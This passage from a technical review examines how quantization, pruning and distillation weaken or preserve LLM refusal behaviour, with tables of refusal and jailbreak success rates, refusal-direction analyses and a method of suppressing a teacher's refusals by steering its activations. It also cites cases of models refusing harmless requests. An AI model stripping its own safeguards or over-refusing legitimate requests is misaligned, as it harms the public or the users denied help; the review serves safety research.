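| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
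| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth version, Mistral at 2 bits, narrowly missed the quality limit. All the changes in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, so each version was probably tested on 220 harmful prompts. The smallest drop in the table would then be 27 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

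The failures were concentrated in a few formats. The last column gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, this time as judged by another language model.

| Format | Versions | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit GGUF | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit GGUF | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit GGUF | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit GGUF | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit GGUF | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
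| 2-bit GGUF | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions failed in this way. Two more, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality along with their refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Only the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 7B passed. But GGUF versions of the same models at about 4 bits hardly changed. Refusals are equally rare whichever method compresses the model, so rarity alone can't explain this difference.

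Differences in software might explain the change in refusal rates. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions with others. Two of the six models apparently had an 8-bit GGUF version as their baseline, so for those models the comparison mixes two kinds of software. Chat models learn to refuse in conversations that mark each speaker's turn in a particular way, and a program that formats conversations differently could change the refusal rate by itself. Rounding errors also seem unlikely to improve quality by 8 points. Testing the uncompressed models in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions would show whether the software caused the change.

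One of the nine cases, phi-2, can't be a loss of refusal training, because the model never had any. Microsoft's *Phi-2* describes it as a base model with no instruction tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft released it as a "non-restricted small model" for safety research. Its refusal rate fell by 55 points, so it must have produced something that counted as a refusal on at least 55% of the prompts before quantization. It may have learned to do this from its training text, some of which was synthetic.

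Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure across the versions of a model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others, so a good quality score doesn't reliably indicate safety in these models. Quality and safety may still be related, because each correlation comes from only a handful of versions, and with so few, a real but modest relationship would often give mixed signs.

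### Counting refusals

Kadadekar counted refusals in two ways, by searching for typical phrases and by asking a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge each answer. The largest gap between the two counts was 65 points, for the 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral. The drops in the first table seem to come from phrase matching, since the largest is 68 points and no change exceeded 57 points by Gemma's count. By that count, the refusal rate of the 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B changed by at most 8 points, below the 10-point threshold.

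*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) gives an example of phrase matching failing to detect refusals. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training typically responds to a harmful request by pointing out that it is illegal and suggesting an alternative. Phrase matching gave this model a refusal rate of zero. An automated grader rated about a third of the model's answers as harmful, possibly because it mistook the long alternatives for help with the original request.

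Kadadekar checked Gemma's judgements by having Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the answers. The two models' labels matched on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten versions changed category. Most mismatches occurred because Sonnet applied a stricter standard to harmful answers that came with a disclaimer. This check makes it less likely that the results depend on errors specific to one model, but both models could make the same errors, and no human checked their labels. The audit was also done by one researcher and covers only single-turn prompts in English.

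Refusals changed in wording as well as in number. A chat model usually starts its refusals in much the same way. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, the number of different openings per 100 refusals rose by about 41, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar built a screening score from four such features:

- the share of refusals that start with the most common opening
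- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
- how varied the openings are overall
- the average length of a refusal

The score adds up the changes in these features, giving more weight to those that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, it flagged all ten problem versions for full safety testing and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43.

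Kadadekar tested the screen on the same 45 versions used to set its weights and cutoff, so the perfect result is probably optimistic. Leaving out one version at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but other versions of the same model stayed in the data, and the features and cutoff didn't change. With only ten problem versions, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%. The screen also needs the model's responses to harmful prompts, which limits how much work it saves, because anyone who has those responses can count the refusals directly.

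### Smaller losses, and some gains

Earlier work was more reassuring about quantization. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that quantized models stayed much safer and more trustworthy than pruned ones, according to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). Prosvirnin and colleagues add that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes improved trustworthiness in that study.

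*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from human raters. Five language experts rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,067 risky questions. They rated 90.6% of the original model's answers as safe, compared with 90.8% for a 4-bit version made with a method called QUIK and 78.8% for a 2-bit version made with another method, QuIP#. About half of the drop at 2 bits came from unsafe answers, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and most of the rest came from gibberish or repeated text.

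Kharinaev and colleagues then tested more versions with a language model as the judge. It agreed with the human raters 92% of the time.

| Version | Safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

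QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4. So neither the number of bits nor the method is enough on its own to predict how much safety a model will lose. Kharinaev and colleagues describe this version of Mistral as unaligned, yet at 2 bits it generally lost at least as much safety as Llama. As with phi-2, a fall in safe answers doesn't necessarily mean that quantization has weakened the effects of safety training.

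In *Silent Alarm*, refusals became slightly more common at 4 bits. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts rose from 75.4% to 78.9% in Qwen3 8B, from 70.6% to 72.8% in Qwen3 4B, from 38.3% to 40.3% in Qwen3 1.7B and from 95.8% to 96.2% in Gemma 2 9B. The largest rise is only 11 prompts, so chance could explain it, but a collapse like those in Kadadekar's audit would have been obvious. Qwen3 8B also refused slightly fewer harmless requests that sounded alarming (3.7%, down from 4.1%), so the models hadn't just become more reluctant to answer.

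Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report much larger losses. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows their results with harmless sample data:

| Method | Original model | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |

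The AWQ results have a different baseline because Chen and colleagues sampled words more randomly when testing it, which made even the original model comply far more often. Comparing these results with the ordinary baseline of 0.3% would exaggerate the harm from quantization.

The other three methods include fine-tuning, here on ten harmless conversations. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without compression, and it probably caused most of the increase in successful attacks, because the 8-bit versions were barely safer than the 4-bit versions. The 8-bit versions' rounding steps are about 16 times finer, so they should have been much safer if rounding were the main cause. Attacks succeeded even more often when the ten examples were harmful.

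### The refusal direction

To find a sign inside a model that it is about to refuse, researchers record its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They treat the resulting list of numbers as a direction, and the model tends to refuse when its activity lies further along it. They compare the directions in two versions of a model using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

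Chhabra and Khalili compared the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the direction in the original models. The similarity was at least 0.99 after quantization and between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning half the weights. They conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction.

Kadadekar's results count against this explanation, because the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those whose refusal rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. Chhabra and Khalili's own results for pruned models also show that similarity is a poor guide to behaviour. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had almost the same similarity to the original, 0.35 and 0.34. The first complied with 17% of harmful requests, close to the original's 16%, but the second complied with 60%.

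Cosine similarity measures a signal's direction but not its strength. Suppose a model refuses whenever the signal along the refusal direction exceeds 5, and a particular harmful request produces 5.4. If quantization weakens the signal by a tenth, the request produces about 4.9 and the model complies, even though the direction hasn't changed. The model now refuses only requests that originally produced more than about 5.6. If most harmful requests originally produced a signal just above 5, a small change like this could remove most of the refusals.

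Kadadekar's results fit a shifted threshold better than erasure, since the direction was nearly intact and the remaining refusals became longer and more varied. But nobody has measured the strength of the signal in these quantized versions. If the threshold has shifted, the signal should separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before, and strengthening it should restore the refusals. If quantization erased the distinction, strengthening the signal would make the model refuse both kinds of request.

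Prosvirnin and colleagues measured something close to this separation. They looked at the words a model was most ready to use just before it answered, and counted those related to danger or refusal. In the original Qwen3 8B, a random harmful prompt had a 97.9% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, compared with 97.3% at 4 bits. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the figure fell from 89.5% to 85.4%, so recognition of danger got slightly worse. But these models kept refusing, so the results can't show what happens inside one that stops.

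Refusal can depend on relatively few weights, so the location of rounding errors may matter more than their total size. Kadadekar identified the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and found that quantization errors were 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in others. But this was equally true of versions that kept their refusals, so it doesn't explain why some models failed.

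### Rounding away small changes

Refusals might also be fragile for a reason unrelated to rarity, which is that post-training changes the weights only slightly. Suppose pretraining sets a weight to 0.50 and refusal training raises it to 0.52. If the rounding step is 0.1, both values become 0.5, and the change from refusal training is lost. Abilities from pretraining would survive because they don't depend on such small differences.

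Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, to talk in a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to 8 bits. On a scale from 0 to 2, the style score was 0.22 before fine-tuning and 1.71 after. Rounding lowered it to between 1.08 and 1.40, depending on the method, while general ability held steady. When they chose the rounding scale to keep each weight as close as possible to its fine-tuned value, the score fell as low as 0.26, almost its level before fine-tuning. Choosing a scale that preserved the direction in which fine-tuning had changed each weight restored the score to as much as 1.76.

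The model was supposed to use this style in every conversation, so it wasn't a rarely used behaviour. However, DeepSeek released the original weights in an 8-bit format, so before fine-tuning each weight already had a value that 8-bit rounding could reproduce. Fine-tuning moved the weights slightly off those values, and rounding could move them back. Most models start with weights scattered between the possible values, so this case particularly favours the theory.

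When weights are scattered, rounding tends to preserve small changes on average. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, raising one from 0.50 to 0.52 makes no difference, but raising one from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. If the weights are evenly spread, raising them all by 0.02 increases the rounded value of one in five by 0.1, so the average increase is still 0.02. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, use this argument to explain why coarse rounding usually preserves small changes that are spread over many weights.

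Yuan and Yuan also found an important exception in unlearning, in which researchers train a model to stop reproducing certain text. Earlier work had found that 4-bit quantization could bring the text back. They traced much of the problem to software that stores the weights in a 16-bit format during training. In this format, the gaps between possible values are wider for larger numbers, so the software rounds away a typical training step of about 0.00001 for any weight larger than about 0.004. On two widely used tests of unlearning, this left 83–95% of the weights unchanged. Nearly all the learning therefore happened in weights close to zero, which some 4-bit formats then round to zero or almost zero.

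To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounded weights during training. It rounded them up or down at random, with probabilities that made the average correct, instead of always choosing the nearest value. 4-bit quantization then raised a score for reproducing the forbidden text by 2.1 points, compared with 24.9 points under ordinary rounding. Training with a more precise copy of the weights worked equally well. Refusal training might be vulnerable in the same way. If so, whether refusals survive quantization would depend partly on the number format a developer used during post-training.

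Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much different stages of post-training changed the weights of several open models. Training on example answers changed the weights by about 15% of their overall size, but training on preferences between answers changed them by only 0.01–0.1%. If rounding cancels small changes, refusals that a model learns from preferences should be easier to lose in quantization than those it learns from examples.

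By a rough calculation, 4-bit rounding changes the weights by about 10% of their size, at least a hundred times as much as preference training does. Behaviour learned from preferences can survive this because the changes made by preference training are far from random. Shiromani found that they affected a model's output between 378 and 22,570 times as much as random changes of the same size. Cancelling many of these changes may also matter little. When Shiromani repeated the preference training of a small open model and rounded the result to 16 bits, 48% of the weights returned to their starting values, but the effect of the changes relative to random ones shifted by only about 3%.

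### Two preferences of equal strength

Behaviour can change sharply even when rounding preserves nearly all of the training. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B a preference for pandas. Some copies learned it from text that mentioned pandas, and others from number sequences written by a panda-loving copy of the model, an effect called subliminal learning. Masud and Shefa stopped training on the panda text early so that both preferences were about equally strong, then quantized the copies with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4. The table shows how likely the models were to name the panda as their favourite animal.

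| Trained on | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences from a panda-loving model | 53–56% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| Text that mentions pandas | 51% | 50–52% | 51–53% |
| Number sequences from an ordinary model | 17% | 17% | 18% |

One method strengthened the preference learned from numbers and the other removed most of it, but the preference learned from text barely changed. The two methods produced rounding errors of almost the same size. Both preserved over 99% of the weight change from training on numbers, measured along its original direction, so rounding had not cancelled the training. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among nearby weights without changing their sizes, the preference's strength relative to ordinary models ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original value.

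A similar sensitivity could explain why quantization reduces refusals in some models and slightly increases them in others. Rarity of use can't explain the difference between the two preferences, because both affect the answer to the same question. The copies trained on numbers had 342 training steps, compared with only 9 for those trained on text, so the difference might come from the size of the weight changes or from the kind of training. The experiment covers only one model and one harmless preference, with two copies of each kind.

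The same design would work for refusals. Researchers could train a model to refuse a certain kind of request and to do something else constantly, such as end every answer with a question. They would use the same number of examples for each behaviour, stop training when both were equally reliable and equally far from failing, and then quantize the model with several methods. If both behaviours faded equally, refusals would be fragile because they come from post-training, not because they are rarely used. If only the refusals faded, rarity would be a more plausible cause, although refusals might also be fragile for some other reason.

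Refusals could also be lost because they are rare in everyday text and so may be missing from the calibration sample. Chhabra and Khalili's pruning results suggest that the choice of sample can matter. They tested Llama 2 with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, which succeeded 9% of the time before pruning. After pruning, the prompts succeeded 24% of the time when the sample contained ordinary instructions and 13% when it contained harmful requests and refusals. Nobody has run the same comparison on the models in Kadadekar's audit. If adding refusals to the GPTQ sample prevented most of the losses, the cause would be their absence from the sample, regardless of how common they were in training.

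## Distilled models

The choice of sample text matters even more in distillation, because the student learns by imitating the teacher on that text. Suppose a developer trains a student on a teacher's answers to 100,000 coding questions. The teacher refuses every harmful request, but none of the questions is harmful, so the transfer data (the examples the student learns from) contain no refusals for a student of any size to imitate.

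A student trained on the coding answers never learns to refuse if it starts from random weights or from a pretrained model without post-training. A student that starts as a chat model already refuses, and the training may leave that behaviour alone or overwrite it. A student can therefore fail to refuse without being short of capacity.

To check whether capacity was the problem, the developer could add a few thousand harmful requests with the teacher's refusals to the training data and train the same student again. If the student then refused reliably and still coded as well as before, it had enough capacity for both, and the problem was the original training data.

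### Refusals overwritten by harmless answers

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families. Before distillation, the students already refused most harmful requests. They were then trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers, and the training gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

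The researchers trained some students on the instructions in a chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, and others on the instructions in plain text. They then tested every student in the chat template. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Student | Test prompts | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
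| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

The damage depended heavily on the test. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no distilled student complied more than 6% of the time.

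These students lost their refusals because new training overrode them, not because the models lacked room. Budathoki and colleagues used LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. At their setting, a block of nine million weights (3,000 by 3,000) gets 48,000 trainable numbers. Deleting these additions would restore the original model, including its refusals.

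The teacher may not have contributed much to this. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on the same chat-formatted answers without a teacher, harmful requests succeeded 53.2% of the time with Gemma on SORRY-Bench and 31.9% with Qwen on HarmBench, both slightly more often than after distillation. With Llama on HarmBench, they succeeded less often without a teacher (22.5%) than with one (39.8%).

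Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of templates matters more than the student's template, which they conclude is the main cause. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat template, Llama's rate on HarmBench was 11.4% or 13.4%, close to the original 12.2%. It rose sharply only when the templates matched, even if both were plain text. Perhaps a student learns less of anything when its teacher's prompts are formatted differently from its own.

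Plain-text training also harms safety more than the main test showed, because that test didn't use plain-text prompts. When the researchers used them, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. Compliance also rose for the Llama and Qwen students, by 15 and 13 percentage points.

In the students trained with the chat template, the refusal direction's similarity to the original was only 0.53 to 0.75, compared with more than 0.97 in Kadadekar's quantized models. Part of this shift may come from how the direction was measured, because the harmless prompts used came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Similarity again predicted behaviour poorly. In the Llama student trained on plain text, it was 0.97, yet harmful requests on HarmBench succeeded more than twice as often as before.

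Distillation on harmless prompts doesn't always do this much damage. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students on their teachers' answers to at most 1,000 such prompts. The Llama 2 student complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests and its teacher with 1. The Qwen2.5 student complied with 6 and its teacher with 4. The students apparently started as copies of their teachers, so the training answers were probably close to what the students would have written anyway.

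König and colleagues then suppressed the teachers' refusals by shifting their internal activity away from the refusal direction, and had them answer the same harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and its new student with 60. The share of the teacher's change that reached the student was

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 61%

For Llama it was 32%. The student can therefore pick up traits that a reader wouldn't notice in the transfer data, much as a preference for pandas passed through number sequences. In the coding example, a teacher that refuses might pass on some tendency to refuse, at least if the student is closely related to it.

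### Students trained on safety reasoning

Adding refusals to the transfer data would solve the problem if missing examples were its only cause. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this approach in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), using seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers received harmful and harmless prompts with a written safety policy, reasoned about what the policy required, and answered. A separate model filtered out unsafe answers. The students then trained on the prompts, reasoning and answers, without the policy.

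This made the students safer, but by different amounts. The success rate of an attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. These two students had different teachers, so their sizes may not explain the gap. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. Weak teachers could also reduce a student's general ability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 48–57% of its general ability after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, despite having far more capacity.

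The students could often refuse the same requests they had complied with. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. Internally, the unsafe answers resembled those of the student before distillation. Picking the answer that least resembled the pre-distillation student's cut successful attacks by 28–35% on average, while picking at random made little difference. The students had learned to refuse but kept their old tendency to comply. This can be explained without a shortage of capacity, though a shortage might make a small student less consistent.

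Including refusals in the transfer data can even make a student less safe. This happened in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), where the training was meant to protect students from attacks in several languages. Attacks on their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, worked only 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation amplified such small flaws. But a student can avoid its teacher's faults. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, while the student learned to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones as often.

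### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train six smaller models to imitate R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared the six with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. All six were worse at identifying discrimination in multiple-choice questions, by 2 to 25 percentage points, but their refusal rates on risky questions differed from those of the chat models by less than 5 points.

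Zhang and colleagues treat the chat models as the distilled models' starting points. For five of the six, Pathmanathan and Huang instead list models without the chat training. If their list is right, most of these comparisons can't show that distillation removed anything, because the starting models had little refusal training to lose. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which already had chat training. After distillation, its refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, but its overall score on the multiple-choice safety questions dropped from 87.4% to 82.6%.

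R1 is also a poor teacher of refusals. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it gave harmful answers to many requests about weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, so a student that complies with such requests may be imitating R1 accurately. When R1's students do refuse, the behaviour can be fragile. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused some prompts depended on the first sentence of its reasoning.

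Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all six students and R1 itself on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and step-by-step reasoning. Refusal rates rose by about 18 points, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. The models were no larger than before, so they already had the capacity to refuse more often. This is the clearest evidence here that the transfer data, not capacity, had limited refusals.

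A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, though. In an example that *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents as a success, the retrained model refuses to name ways of executing a person. The original model had answered with historical methods, which many encyclopedias also list.

### Rare classes and confident teachers

Distillation can reduce accuracy on rare classes even when the student is as large as its teacher. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, trained image classifiers and then trained new networks of the same design to imitate them. In one dataset, CIFAR-100-LT, the most common of 100 classes had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Compared with ordinary training, distillation raised overall accuracy on this dataset by about 1 percentage point but lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2 points.

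The student had the same capacity as a network trained without a teacher, so capacity can't explain the loss. Lukasik and colleagues found that the teacher was often confidently wrong about new images from the classes it had learned badly. A student that learns to generalize like its teacher makes the same mistakes, and the students generally did worse than their teachers on these classes. Relying less on the teacher for these classes improved accuracy on them and kept roughly the same overall gain.

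Rarity alone didn't predict the harm. In a ten-class dataset with the same 100-to-1 imbalance, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. That dataset's rarest class had about 50 images, compared with about 5 in the 100-class dataset, which may have been enough for the teacher to learn it. On ImageNet, where most classes have similar numbers of images, distillation between networks of the same size lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points while average accuracy rose by 0.4. The effect on a class seems to depend on whether the teacher has learned it, and rarity is one reason it might not have.

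### Pruning, quantization and distillation compared

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantization and distillation on the same tests. The table shows retention for some of the techniques. Pruning removed half the weights, quantization used 4 bits, and the distilled students had roughly half their teachers' parameters.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Exam questions in 14 languages | Reasoning | Following instructions | Refusing misuse |
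|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned (Wanda) | 84% | 73% | 40% | 73% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantized (AWQ) | 100% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantized (GPTQ) | 100% | 88% | 81% | 89% | 102% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 92% | 76% | 47% | 49% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95% | 76% | 61% | 45% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pruned (Wanda) | 90% | 90% | 79% | 84% | 94% |
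| Qwen2.5 7B, quantized (GPTQ) | 99% | 98% | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 92% | 88% | 57% | 91% | 89% |

Knowledge was among the best-preserved abilities under every method. Pruning damaged reasoning more than any other ability. Quantization did the same in Llama, but the damage was much smaller. The Minitron students lost about half their ability to follow instructions and an even larger share of their refusals. The instruction test has only 300 prompts, and the original Llama passed 28% of them, so small differences in the instruction column mean little.

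This comparison measures something different from that of Jin and colleagues, whose results it seems to contradict. They found that pruned models lost facts before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Their models had to produce each fact themselves, whereas the knowledge tests here are multiple-choice, and several of them test common sense. On the broadest exam, the pruned Llama's score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, it kept only 43% of its original score. None of the tests targets obscure facts, so high scores on them don't show that the models kept those facts.

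Reasoning scores still fell further, with the same pruned model keeping only a quarter of its score on school maths. Long calculations are fragile because errors accumulate, regardless of how rarely the model uses the skill. If compression lowers a model's accuracy from 98% to 90% on each step, its accuracy on a ten-step problem falls from 82% to 35%. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that reasoning also suffers because researchers usually check new compression methods on the knowledge tests, and the methods that do well on them become popular.

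Training data, and not only reduced capacity, may explain why the two Minitron students refuse less often than the original model. Both went through the same distillation procedure, but one had lost layers and the other had narrower ones. The narrower student kept more of its reasoning ability (61% against 47%), so the shape of the network affected reasoning. Their refusal rates were almost identical, at 35.6% and 36.0%, down from 87.0% in the original. The training that von Rad and colleagues describe has no separate post-training stage, so it may have included few refusals for the students to imitate. The lack of that stage would also explain their trouble following instructions. Low-Rank Clone kept most of its refusals and its ability to follow instructions, so distillation doesn't have to destroy either, but it had a different teacher and used a different method.

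Accuracy didn't consistently fall more in less-resourced languages than in widely used ones under any of the three approaches. The Minitron students kept slightly less of their accuracy in less-resourced languages, but the AWQ version of Llama kept slightly more (99%, against 96% in widely used languages).

The Minitron students' lost refusals barely show in the combined safety score. Minitron-Depth scores 86% because the score averages its 41% retention on refusing misuse with 101% on resisting jailbreaks and 117% on not refusing harmless requests. The jailbreak figure is doubtful, because the automated judge's verdict matched a human's on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, and several different models have identical jailbreak scores to two decimal places.

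## Confidence and calibration after compression

A chat model may decline to answer because a request is harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. Both behaviours are rare, since most conversations don't call for them. But a model computes probabilities, which indicate its confidence, for every answer it gives. If compression damaged rarely used behaviours first, models should stop saying "I don't know" while their probabilities stayed about as reliable as before. Most of the experiments below measure the probabilities, which are easier to test.

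### Two ways to measure confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

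Here is an invented example with 100 answers and two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| Unsure | 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

The model in the table gets 67 of 100 answers right. If another model got the same 67 right but gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be no help in finding the 33 mistakes. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model with the same confidence in every answer scores 50%, which is no better than chance. The model in the table scores about 61% despite its worse calibration,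 assuming all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

### Small average changes in language models

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, tested models that are now several generations old. They quantized them to 4 bits with GPTQ and compared their confidence on multiple-choice questions. These are the results for four models with about 7 billion parameters on a task that involves choosing how a short passage continues:

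| Model | Confidence in the chosen answer | Confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.3% → 96.3% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT | 96.5% → 96.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral | 96.9% → 96.9% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA | 96.8% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

Confidence in the correct answer fell significantly in all four models after quantization, but this measure mostly tracks accuracy. The models gave about 96% probability to whichever answer they chose, even when it was wrong. The correct answer therefore had a probability near one when the model chose it and near zero otherwise, so the average was close to the model's accuracy, which was 56.9% for the original LLaMA. After quantization, the models were about as overconfident as before and wrong slightly more often.

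Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure. This is partly because the same change in a model's raw scores moves a middling probability more than one near 100%. A change that lowers a probability from 50% to 38% would lower one of 99% only to about 98.4%. If models tend to be less sure about obscure subjects, their confidence there should shift more, but the test questions were mainly about common sense and basic science, and the researchers didn't sort them by rarity.

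In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (August 2025), Singh and Sajjad reported mostly small changes in confidence and calibration in five models quantized to 4 and 8 bits. The 4-bit versions were usually slightly less confident than the originals. Calibration error tended to fall in Mistral 7B, stayed level or rose in two Qwen models, and rose in some cases and fell in others in Llama 2 7B at 4 bits. The largest drop in confidence was 13%, for the 4-bit Llama on a test of recognizing toxic comments. Its accuracy on that test fell by 14%, so the drop in confidence was appropriate.

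An average could still hide changes in particular subjects. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits, and compared four subject areas. One measure was the M-ratio, which divides how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by an estimate of how good the model is at the task. Arts and literature had the highest M-ratio of the four subjects at 16 bits (1.54) and the lowest at 5 bits (0.61). The other three subjects stayed in the same order relative to each other.

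Discrimination told a different story:

| Subject | Discrimination at 16 bits | Discrimination at 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| History | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| Geography | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Science | 64.3% | 61.9% |

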